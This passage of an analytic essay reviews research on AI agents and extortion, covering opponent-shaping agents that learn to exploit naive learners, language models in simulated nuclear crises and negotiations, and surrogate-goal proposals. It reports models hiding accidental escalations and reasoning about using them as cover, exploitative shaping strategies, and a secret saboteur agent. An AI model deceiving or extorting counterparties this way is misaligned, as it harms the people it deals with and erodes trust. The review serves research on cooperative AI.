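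The formulas describe long-run averages, so they may be of little use for a game with only a few rounds. Sixty rounds seem to be enough, because the scores in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment fitted the predicted relation reasonably well. But if the furniture chain only has until Friday, it doesn't have 60 rounds in which to teach the lamp maker anything.

Bob also has to recognize what Alice is doing. With χ = 3, she defects after 15 percent of the rounds in which both cooperated. In the experiment where a computer reversed one move in eight, a perfectly cooperative partner would have defected 12.5 percent of the time, and Bob would need hundreds of rounds to tell these rates apart. The difference is clearer after rounds in which Alice alone defected. She then cooperates only 27 percent of the time, whereas a tit-for-tat player with that error rate would cooperate 87.5 percent of the time.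 But Bob gets this evidence only from rounds in which he cooperates. If he defects forever after her first defection, he won't find out whether it was extortion or an accident.

### Learning to steer another learner

Press and Dyson found their strategies with algebra, but AI agents can discover similar ones through reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its policy to get more reward. A naive learner, the simplest kind of learning agent, treats the other player as a fixed part of its environment. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners usually end up defecting against each other.

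Opponent shaping is an attempt to influence what another agent learns. The first well-known method, LOLA, comes from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and *V*₁ the first agent's expected reward. A naive learner changes θ₁ to raise *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent instead tries to raise

*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the change that the other agent is about to make in response. An agent that rewards cooperation and punishes defection will push the other's next change toward cooperation, and LOLA takes this benefit into account. Two LOLA agents often learned tit-for-tat.

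LOLA accounts for only one step of the other agent's learning and requires knowledge of how that agent learns. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi et al., 2022) removed both restrictions with a method called M-FOS, which treats a whole game as one move in a larger game. After each game, the opponent updates its policy and M-FOS chooses its own policy for the next one to maximize its total payoff over the series. An M-FOS agent can therefore accept a poor result now if doing so makes the opponent easier to exploit later.

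Lu and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, M-FOS was the first method to learn Press and Dyson's extortion. In their version of the game, mutual cooperation is worth −1 and mutual defection −2. M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. By comparison, LOLA averaged only −1.30 and its naive opponent −1.52.

The naive learner's score of −2.14 is worse than it would have got by always defecting, which guarantees at least −2. Under Press and Dyson's strategy, the extorted player can always gain by cooperating. But a shaper that keeps changing its policy can leave a learner worse off than if it had always defected.

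Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, found the same with language models. They trained pairs of agents built on gemma-2-2b, a small open model. The naive agent updated after every 20-round game, while the shaper updated only after five such games with the naive agent. The shaper's prompt also included a running count of past outcomes.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
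|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first reduced its cooperation, then held it at a level that kept the other agent cooperating, and finally almost stopped cooperating. Agents that began more cooperative ended up slightly worse off. An ordinary learner given a summary of past outcomes didn't produce these results, so the shaper's advantage didn't come from extra information alone.

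A naive learner could have protected itself in the prisoner's dilemma by always defecting, which would have earned it at least 1 instead of 0.10. That is an argument for fixed refusal, but an agent that can't be influenced also misses the gains that influence can bring. Being open to influence helped the naive learner in the stag hunt, where both players do best if they coordinate, and in a modified prisoner's dilemma where the shaper's own highest reward came from mutual cooperation. In the modified game, the naive learner got 2.86, up from 1.00 without a shaper.

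All of these agents chose from fixed moves and couldn't negotiate in words. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one small model, so their experiment doesn't show whether larger models would be harder to exploit or better at exploiting others.

### When two shapers meet

A shaper designed for naive learners may meet another shaper. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA agents as "arrogant" because each assumes it can shape the other without being shaped itself. M-FOS learned to exploit both naive learners and LOLA agents.

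Two M-FOS agents can learn to cooperate. Lu and colleagues first trained each one mostly against naive learners, then gradually replaced these with another M-FOS agent. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, investigated why mutual extortion can lead to cooperation. They used sequence models, which can adapt to a partner during a game without changing their weights.

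Researchers first trained an agent against many random strategies, so it learned to work out which strategy it was facing and respond well. They then froze this agent and trained a second one against it, which learned to extort it. Finally, they trained two of these extortionate agents against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, first within a game and then across games, until both were cooperative.

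Agents also learned to cooperate in a single stage of training when half of their games were against random strategies and half against other learners. When Weis and colleagues removed the random strategies, the agents defected against each other. The same happened when they told each agent whom it was facing. An agent with that information doesn't need to adapt during the game, so its partner can't steer it toward cooperation. Better information about Alice helps Bob resist extortion, but in these experiments, knowing the other player removed the pressure that made both sides cooperate.

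Shapers that have not trained together can do much worse. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments between shapers, including M-FOS, the related method SHAPER, and their own method, DUOS. DUOS learns a rule for updating its policy and doesn't need access to the opponent's policy or rewards.

DUOS cooperated in 16.4 percent of rounds by the end of its prisoner's dilemma games with a naive learner, while the naive learner cooperated in 92.9 percent. When Lee and colleagues replayed the games with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1 percent of rounds. DUOS therefore got its results by changing its behavior over time, so an opponent looking for a fixed extortionate strategy would not have found one.

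DUOS reached 99.8 percent mutual cooperation when paired with copies of itself, partly because of how Lee and colleagues trained it. It played against itself for two-fifths of its training, and in those games each copy received the average of the two scores. DUOS also had the best overall score in the prisoner's dilemma tournament, although it earned less than its opponent in six of eight pairings. An agent earns more by cooperating for 3 points each than by beating an opponent 2.10 to 1.30.

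The results were different in Chicken, where a crash was worth 0 to both drivers, swerving for someone who went straight was worth 1, and swerving together was worth 3. M-FOS and SHAPER went straight and DUOS didn't yield, so its games against them mostly ended in crashes. Of the seven agents, DUOS came third, behind a naive learner, and M-FOS and SHAPER were among the last three.

Lee and colleagues suspect that M-FOS and SHAPER learned mainly to exploit, because they had trained only against naive learners. DUOS had a different problem, since it was using a rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is the best reply to a defector. In Chicken, going straight is the worst reply to someone who goes straight. In a version of the tournament without SHAPER, a DUOS rule trained on Chicken scored 2.11, while the rule from the prisoner's dilemma scored 1.81. So an agent can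 learn to be firm in a game where this does it little harm, then apply the same rule in a game where it does much more.

Other training methods aim for firmness without exploitation. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), language-model agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with cooperators and with each other but defected against defectors, which is close to what a supporter of the never-yield rule would want. However, Lee and colleagues left Advantage Alignment out of their tournament because it failed their tests for reproducing earlier results.

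### Trained apart under different standards

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) examines situations with several reasonable ways to cooperate. The motivating case is two companies that train negotiating agents separately and don't coordinate before using them. Each agent may then cooperate well with its own copies but follow a fairness standard that the other agent doesn't share, a problem the paper calls normative disagreement.

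In the simplest of their games, two players each choose one of two options and get nothing unless their choices match. If both choose the first, one player gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose the second, each gets 2. The first option gives a larger total, while the second is more equal. Tossing a coin to decide which option both players choose maximizes the product of their average payoffs, as in the Nash bargaining solution.

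Stastny and colleagues trained agents with LOLA and with a form of tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat agent learned one policy for cooperating under a given standard and another for punishing a partner that departed from it. Agents trained separately usually cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and in the Coin Game, a similar game played on a grid. In games with several fair outcomes, they did slightly worse when they shared a standard and much worse when they didn't.

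LOLA agents have no explicit fairness standard, but separate training runs of the choice game still settled on different options, and agents from different runs then failed to coordinate.

The other game with several fair outcomes was a version of the Coin Game in which both players had to collect certain coins together. Collecting only those coins gave the largest total but favored one player. Under a standard that also valued equality, the disadvantaged player could sometimes take a coin for itself. The table gives the scores for tit-for-tat agents. A score of 0 means cooperation failed, and 1 is the best possible result under at least one of the standards.

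| First agent accepts | Second agent accepts largest total | Second agent accepts equality | Second agent accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with different standards scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 in the other, probably because they clash only if the disadvantaged player's standard is equality. That player takes an extra coin, which is fair by its standard, and its partner punishes it for defecting. If the disadvantaged player's standard is only the total, it never takes the coin, so its partner has nothing to punish. Stastny and colleagues confirm that the agents sometimes classed moves made under another fair standard as defections and punished them. Such punishments are false positives under the retaliation rule, even though the agent observed the other's move correctly.

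Their remedy is to give an agent a list of acceptable standards. When its partner departs from the current standard but the move fits another on the list, the agent picks again from the list at random. It punishes only moves that fit none of the standards. One flexible agent prevents most of the damage. The score rises from 0.12 to 0.69 if the second agent is flexible, and to 0.91 if the first one is.

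The agents must still share at least one standard. Stastny and colleagues wrote the lists by hand and let each agent know the other's rewards, which real negotiators often hide. A selfish agent could also look for a standard that favors it and present its demands as a sincere view of fairness.

Flexible agents also tend to give way to stubborn ones. If one agent accepts either standard and the other accepts only equality, they end up with equality. Each company therefore has a reason to list only the standard it prefers, but if both do so, the agents disagree again.

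Stastny and colleagues prove that this tradeoff is partly unavoidable. Suppose that when both agents follow the same standard, neither can gain by changing its policy alone. Then when their standards differ, neither can get more than it would if both followed the standard it likes less. In the choice game, the first player can get at most 2 and the second at most 1. If the first player could get more than 2 by insisting on the largest total against a partner who wanted equality, it would never have agreed to equality. An agent can do better against partners with different standards by being more flexible, but others can then exploit it.

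## Language models in negotiations and simulated crises

A company can let a language model negotiate without training it to bargain. The model still has habits learned from human writing and later training, and these may amount to a policy on threats that nobody chose. Researchers have looked for such habits in simulated nuclear crises, where a model can yield or retaliate on every turn, and in everyday bargaining over prices, projects and road space.

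### Nuclear crises without concessions

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, which made 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, so each saw the other's announcement and action only after making its own move.

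The models chose from 30 actions. Eight were conciliatory, ranging from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. The other 21 escalated from diplomatic protests through conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each action had a number that the models couldn't see, such as 80 for a full-scale conventional assault, 125 for the first hint of nuclear weapons and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

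No model ever chose a conciliatory action, even when it was losing badly, so in this narrow sense they all behaved as if they had a never-yield rule. They did sometimes reduce the violence without conceding anything, and they returned their forces to the starting positions in about 7 percent of their moves. In a game against itself, Claude gave the usual argument for such a rule, that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve," and ordered multiple nuclear strikes.

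But the game gave the models little reason to concede. On each turn, the side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points won the game. A model could propose a ceasefire, but no game could end with both sides accepting one. The instructions also favored escalation. In one scenario the models read that allies would defect if they backed down, and in another that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction." A person who wanted to win would probably have ignored the conciliatory options too. The result is therefore weak evidence about how these models would respond to a compromise worth accepting.

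The models were all reluctant to concede in the nuclear game, but they differed more in how they retaliated. GPT-5.2 made 241 conditional threats, compared with Claude's 34, but in games without a deadline GPT-5.2 rarely followed them with comparable force. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low and often went further when they were high. In an earlier tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, which Payne ran with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, Gemini retaliated against defectors, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even where this was disastrous for them.

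Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27 percent of the 285 conditional threats in the nuclear games. Claude's threats worked 29 percent of the time and GPT-5.2's 27 percent, so Claude's better record of acting on its warnings made almost no immediate difference. Payne concludes that threats provoke escalation more often than compliance. However, the other 73 percent includes opponents who carried on as before, and there is no comparison with turns without threats. If opponents de-escalated after only 15 percent of those turns, for example, threats would have helped. The evidence on nuclear strikes and the most extreme nuclear threats is a little clearer, since opponents backed off after only 4 of 28 such moves.

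Payne also argues that conflict sped up when both sides believed each other's threats. This claim rests mainly on Claude's game against itself, in which the two copies found each other credible, reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but their game lasted all 40 turns and never went beyond hints of nuclear use. Two copies of Gemini, which didn't trust each other's announcements, reached the nuclear level on the first turn. The three games also used different scenarios. Credibility more likely speeds up a conflict between agents known for escalating and slows one between agents known for restraint.

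### Accidents that nobody admitted

Once a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the game sometimes replaced it with an action one to three steps higher. The chance was 5, 10 or 15 percent, depending on the risk of miscalculation the model had reported. Only the affected side learned that the escalation was an accident. Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games.

No model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts invited it to consider this. Some tried to take advantage of the confusion instead. Claude reasoned that an accident might "provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear move, and Gemini planned to exploit the reputation for recklessness that an accident had given it. Opponents usually assumed the escalation was deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had "a consistent escalation bias." Mistaking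 an accident for a deliberate move can start the kind of spiral that Jervis described.

Assuming intent was more reasonable against some models than others. Suppose accidents affect 10 percent of a model's nuclear moves, and the model deliberately goes beyond its announcement on 60 percent of the rest, as Claude did at the highest levels. Only about one in six of its surprise escalations would involve an accident. For a model that deliberately exceeds its announcements 10 percent of the time, close to GPT-5.2's overall rate, about half would. An agent with a retaliation rule would respond to both models the same way. Admitting the accident might not have helped, since a model that had escalated on purpose could have sent the same message.

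Three attacks in the tournament reached the level of all-out nuclear war, and only one of them, by Gemini, was deliberate. The other two were by GPT-5.2, which had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and tactical strikes that it called "strictly limited" in the other, but accidents escalated both into attacks on the enemy's capital and cities. GPT-5.2 had tried to stop just short of all-out war, which is risky when an accident can escalate an action by several steps.

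### How deadlines changed the games

Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won by then, the side with more territory won. Two of the three models did very differently in the games with deadlines than in those without. The win counts below exclude games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline |
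|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |

In one game, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn of a contest for mineral deposits. It wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat," so it launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

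GPT-5.2's earlier restraint also misled opponents. With one turn left in a 12-turn standoff, Claude was close to total victory and took an unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2 was losing its resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy major cities and won the game. A supplier that had watched the furniture chain's agent give way for months could be just as wrong about what the agent would do on the last day before a deadline.

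Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios they appeared in. Two of the four scenarios with deadlines also told the model that its country or government faced destruction. But GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear strikes in every game with a deadline, including those in the other two scenarios, so time pressure is probably part of the explanation.

### Asking the same question five times

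The models in these games were trying to beat an opponent, whereas *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested what models recommend when there is nothing to win. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising, added sentences about the stakes and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers from eight models.

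In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of their answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2 percent of its answers.

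GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, and in Payne's it reached the level of nuclear strikes in 64 percent of its games. Part of the gap arises because Payne counts games, while the benchmark counts answers. If a model chose a nuclear strike 2 percent of the time on each of 15 turns, it would do so at least once in about 26 percent of games. Payne's 64 percent also includes the two most extreme nuclear threats, because they rank above a limited strike on the ladder. The rest probably comes from differences in the studies' designs. The benchmark has no opponent, score or history of broken promises, and a model loses nothing by recommending restraint.

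The benchmark also shows that the models often answered the same prompt differently. All five of a model's answers matched for only 43 percent of escalation prompts, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 24 percent of the prompts, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

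This much variation would be a serious problem in an agent meant to keep a commitment. A model that gave its usual answer 85 percent of the time would give it five times in a row about 44 percent of the time, close to the benchmark's figure. If an agent refused an extortionist's demand 85 percent of the time and considered each request afresh, someone who could ask five times would have a better than even chance of getting a yes.

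An extortionist could also look for the wording that works best. In the benchmark, models chose nuclear options 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike raised the rate by up to 8 percentage points. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

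Some unpredictability can be useful for the retaliation rule. In the best commitment that Baliga and colleagues found, the defender sets the odds of retaliating according to the evidence. A model whose answers happen to vary is also unpredictable, but nobody has chosen its odds.

Jensen and colleagues gave the models no rule to follow and used a setting that lets answers vary. Their results show that one answer poorly predicts what a model will do next time, but they can't show how well a model would follow a policy it was given.

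### Firmness in price negotiations

Models seem to be much better at keeping a simple limit. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a price limit and had each one bargain 1,800 times with a computer program. In a third of these negotiations, no price was acceptable to both sides. Twelve models never made a deal in these cases, and the other did so about once in 600 attempts. The researchers used a setting that makes answers as repeatable as possible, and a price limit is easy to check. A model that never breaks a price limit could still refuse extortion inconsistently, because it would first have to decide what counts as extortion.

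The next table covers the negotiations in which a deal was possible. The gain is the difference between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. The last two rows show negotiators that follow simple rules instead of using a language model. With each offer, they give up a fixed share of the distance to their own limit.

| Negotiator | Deals reached | Share of the gain in completed deals | Share of the gain overall |
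|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 70% | 69% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95% | 72% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 61% | 61% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52% | 36% | 19% |
| Rule that concedes 30% | 99.9% | 39% | 39% |
| Rule that concedes 1% | 92% | 30% | 27% |

GLM-5.1 got slightly more than Claude out of each deal, but it failed to close enough deals that this advantage disappeared. Comparing the two rules comes closest to testing firmness by itself. The rule that barely conceded did worse on every measure, though it might have done better against an opponent programmed differently.

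Most models got the least from a counterpart that bargained hard and sent messages meant to pressure them. Every model also did worse when the counterpart's messages revealed its attitude than when they were neutral, even though the messages never changed the price the counterpart had already decided on. Zhang and colleagues think friendly messages led the models to concede too much and pressure disrupted their bargaining. An extortionist may therefore gain something from tone alone.

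Firmness worked better in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), where language models bargained with one another. As a seller, Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded slowly and kept 73 percent of the gain. It reached a deal 92 percent of the time, the lowest rate among sellers, but losing one deal in 12 is a small loss for such a large share. OpenAI's o3 avoided much of this tradeoff. It opened by asking for about three times its costs, while the other models asked for about twice theirs, then conceded enough to close most deals.

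*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a large competition between negotiating agents that people designed by writing prompts. It found that warmth was crucial to success, and that prompts emphasizing dominance helped agents claim more value when they reached a deal but had no significant effect on other outcomes. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, found that more capable models obtained more of the available value and more reliably avoided contracts that would leave them worse off than no deal.

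These results suggest that a negotiator can gain by starting with a high price and coming down slowly, as long as it does come down. The never-yield rule doesn't forbid this, but an agent that treats every high opening price as extortion would refuse to negotiate with o3, which might have settled for much less.

### When honest agents block a deal

Negotiations failed much more often in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026). One agent represented self-driving cars and the other human drivers, and both used Gemma3-12B, a small Google model. They had five rounds to divide the road, and each round of delay reduced the value of a deal by a tenth. If their claims still exceeded the whole road after five rounds, each group received space in proportion to its traffic. The agents agreed in 69 percent of 1,080 trials. They agreed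 less often when both groups had the same amount of traffic, even though an equal split might then seem the obvious solution.

In every failed negotiation, at least one agent responded to a pushy or dismissive message by raising its own claim, compared with only 2.7 percent of successful ones. The contrast probably exaggerates the effect of such exchanges, because a successful negotiation could end in the first round, while a failed one always lasted all five and gave the agents more chances to quarrel. Still, these agents raised their claims rather than just refusing to yield, and they did so in response to messages that weren't threats. Zhou and colleagues classed a message as a threat only if the agent said it would make things worse for an opponent that didn't give way.

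Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, added an agent that really was acting in bad faith, with the secret goal of making every negotiation fail. Groups of five agents, including this saboteur, negotiated 20 projects in a row, and each project needed four votes. In the main setting, two of the four honest agents had instructions to bargain hard by holding out for more than their minimum until they had evidence that the others wouldn't offer more. Every project had a deal that met all four honest agents' minimums, and they could have passed it without the saboteur's vote.

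Even so, groups using Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed only 47 percent of the time, and those using Grok 4.1 Fast only 41.5 percent. The hard bargainers rejected 72 percent of the proposals that met their own minimum in the Gemini groups and 81 percent in the Grok groups. In round 8 of 15, one Grok agent wrote that it was "way too early to settle." The saboteur then needed only one honest agent to vote no as well.

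Some groups also rated one another's trustworthiness after each project. By the fifth project, these agents had usually identified the saboteur, but they still rejected good offers from everyone else, and agreement did not rise significantly until they also received instructions on how to use the ratings. With both ratings and instructions, Grok's groups agreed 9 to 23 percentage points more often than without ratings, while Gemini's benefited less. The same instructions helped little when the ratings were random or all equal.

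The agents sometimes distrusted the wrong party. With one rating method, most of the proposals that Gemini agents received from someone they distrusted came from honest hard bargainers. An agent that keeps refusing in order to get a better deal looks much like one that wants the talks to fail. A party with a never-yield rule could easily attract the same suspicion and lose votes or partners as a result.

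Some models had the opposite problem. GPT-5.4-Mini, running without extended reasoning, reached a deal in 99.5 percent of negotiations, but about two thirds of those deals left at least one party below its own minimum. A company that switched models could replace a stubborn negotiator with one that concedes too much, even if it kept the same instructions. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), a comparison that includes two versions of Chicken, also found that models from different companies and generations vary in how they cooperate.

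Clearer procedures may prevent some accidental impasses. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested two models, with 30 trials per model in each condition. Both models always reached agreement when they had to exchange offers in a fixed format. In free conversation, one model failed to reach agreement once and the other failed twice.

### Policies that researchers assigned

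None of these studies gave some agents a never-yield policy, left others free to decide, and compared the results. Sarker and colleagues came fairly close by running groups with one hard bargainer and groups with two. But the two settings used different projects and minimums, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the extra hard bargainer.

*The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025) assigned a fixed policy to the threatener instead. In a simulation of a shared resource, an agent announced that it would take 25 units every month and use up everything if anyone opposed it. Its instructions were never to negotiate and to escalate when challenged. An experiment on the never-yield rule would also need to fix the policy of the agents facing this threatener. It could borrow test cases from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), where an airline threatens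 an airport during talks about landing fees, in either a calm or an aggressive tone.

The existing results also come from role-play with no real losses, and a model may be bolder in what looks like a game. GPT-5.2's results without a deadline come from only four games against other models, and companies have since released newer models. Payne recommends testing models under different kinds of time pressure before calling them safe. The same advice applies to a model instructed to refuse extortion, since it might follow those instructions for weeks and abandon them on the last day.

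## Policies that resist extortion without refusing every demand

An agent can discourage extortion without refusing every demand by making sure that others gain no more from threatening it, or asking it for an unfair share, than from dealing with it fairly. Several proposals aim to do this while avoiding some of the impasses and fights that a blanket policy of refusal causes.

### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

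Yudkowsky proposes that an agent accept unfair offers with a probability just low enough to make them less profitable than fair ones. Suppose two people are dividing $10, and the responder thinks $5 each is fair. If the proposer demands $6, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then averages slightly less than the $5 they would have gotten by asking for an equal split. For a larger demand *d*, the probability of acceptance must be below 5/*d*.

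| Proposer demands | Responder accepts just under | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Average loss from failed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $7 | 71% | $5.00 | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $8 | 63% | $5.00 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $9 | 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

Yudkowsky would go a little further below the limit as demands get greedier, so that asking for $8 earns less than asking for $7.

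This rule wastes less than the never-yield rule when the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair. If the proposer sincerely believes that keeping $6 of the $10 is fair, a responder who always refuses destroys the whole $10, while one who follows this rule destroys about a sixth of it on average. The saving shrinks as the two sides' ideas of fairness move apart, and if the proposer believes $9 is fair, the average loss rises to 44 percent.

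The rule also helps in the earlier clash between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. If B demands the Nash solution, which gives A 5 and B 10, A thinks B should get only 6.67 and accepts about two thirds of the time. A then averages 3.33 and B 6.67. If A demands the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead, B accepts about three quarters of the time and each averages 5. Both results are much better than an impasse. Yudkowsky's lists of fallback deals gave a larger total, 4.8 and 6.4, because they replace the chance of complete failure with a slightly worse deal.

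In Chicken, with the payoffs used earlier, a driver who goes straight gets 5 if the other swerves, the one who swerves loses 1, and a crash costs each of them 100. A fair arrangement is to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 2 to each on average. Against a driver who has committed to going straight, the other can swerve with probability *p* as long as

5*p* − 100(1 − *p*) < 2

This holds if *p* is below 102/105, or about 97 percent. At exactly 97 percent, the committed driver averages 1.85, less than he would have got from the coin toss. The driver who follows the rule loses about 4 on average, compared with 100 for one who never swerves.

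### When the calculation goes wrong

The result depends heavily on how much the other driver loses in a crash. If he loses only 20, an agent that swerves 97 percent of the time gives him an average of 4.25 when he commits to going straight. That is more than twice the fair payoff, so he gains by committing. The table shows how the rule changes with the other driver's loss if the agent using it still loses 100 in a crash.

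| A crash costs the committed driver | Highest safe chance of swerving | Average for the driver using the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97% | −3.8 |
| 20 | 88% | −12.9 |
| 2 | 57% | −43.4 |

So the rule gives the least protection against opponents with little to lose. It also gives opponents a reason to pretend that a crash would be ruinous for them, because the driver following the rule will then swerve more often. Schelling's threateners lied in the more usual direction, pretending that carrying out a threat would hardly hurt them.

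An agent that knows nothing about the other side's payoffs can't calculate a safe probability of yielding. The cautious choice is to always refuse, or to yield so rarely that threats would be unprofitable under any plausible payoffs. Either choice returns the agent to the never-yield rule or something close to it, and this is the situation bounded agents are most likely to face.

Extortion adds another difficulty, because a refusal doesn't automatically cost the extortionist anything. By the earlier calculation, Bob can pay Alice's $1,000 demand just under a third of the time and still make her threat unprofitable, provided she presses her button whenever he refuses. If she threatens him anyway, he loses about $7,000 on average instead of $10,000. But if she is bluffing and will drop the matter when he refuses, a one-third chance of payment earns her about $333 per threat at no risk. Bob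 should never pay a bluffer, but he may not be able to tell whether Alice is bluffing.

Repeated offers cause a similar problem if the responder treats each one separately. A proposer who demands $6, and asks again if refused, will succeed within two attempts 97 percent of the time and average $5.83. He does even better by first demanding $9, which the responder accepts 56 percent of the time, and offering an equal split if she refuses. He then averages $7.22. As long as a fair deal remains available after a refusal, he gains on average by making the greedy offer first if there is any chance she will accept it.

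The responder could therefore reject unfair offers until she reaches what is clearly the last one, and randomize only then. Or she could refuse to deal again after turning down an unfair offer. That would close the loophole, but she would lose some deals with people who improve their offers for good reasons, such as discovering that their alternative is worse than they thought.

Threateners may also ignore the rule altogether. In a game of chicken, a driver should always swerve for a boulder, since swerving doesn't encourage boulders. An opponent therefore gains by seeming just as unresponsive. Companies do something like this when they send angry customers to staff who can't authorize refunds. Yudkowsky would treat these rigid opponents like flexible ones, including a driver who has thrown out his steering wheel, but threateners can use the same reasoning to ignore their targets' rules.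 He has also acknowledged that he was describing what a solution should look like and could not derive one from first principles.

The rule limits the damage in a single game even if opponents ignore it. The risk builds up over many games, though, as it did in the repeated naval crises, so a 3 percent chance of a crash may be acceptable when a crash means lost sales but not when it means war.

### Redirecting threats to something harmless

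Another approach tries to make the threatened harm unimportant without changing the extortionist's chances of success. It gives the agent an extra goal that others can threaten, chosen so that thwarting it doesn't harm the person the agent works for. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann, who called the extra goal a surrogate goal, first wrote about it publicly in 2017, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a web page by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems.

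*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob's AI agent decides how to respond, and he instructs it to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the ads. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success and at the same cost to herself. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

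Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $2,000 and earn Alice $1,000, the ads would cost Bob $5,000, and his agent refuses 40 percent of the time. If Alice always carries out her threats, the averages are:

| Alice threatens to | Alice's average | Bob's average |
|---|---|---|
| Spend $100 on ads | +$560 | −$3,200 |
| Burn $100 | +$560 | −$1,200 |

Bob still loses $1,200 because his agent often gives in. A surrogate goal protects him when someone carries out a threat, including when this happens because one side misjudged the other's commitment, but it doesn't stop extortionists from taking his money. A successful never-yield rule would reduce his loss to zero. But Alice has no reason to object to the surrogate goal, and it doesn't require Bob to decide which demands are fair.

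Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes an agent that cares about its own survival and adopts a surrogate goal, a strong wish to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across. Such spheres almost never occur, so the goal shouldn't distract the agent in ordinary life. The surrogate goal also needs to be separate from the original one. Adopting the goal of preventing murder would gain the agent little, because a death threat would target both goals at once. A goal that can be frustrated to any degree, such as preventing large spheres, may work better than an all-or-nothing goal, since an extortionist who wants a bigger threat can threaten to make a bigger sphere instead of threatening the agent's life.

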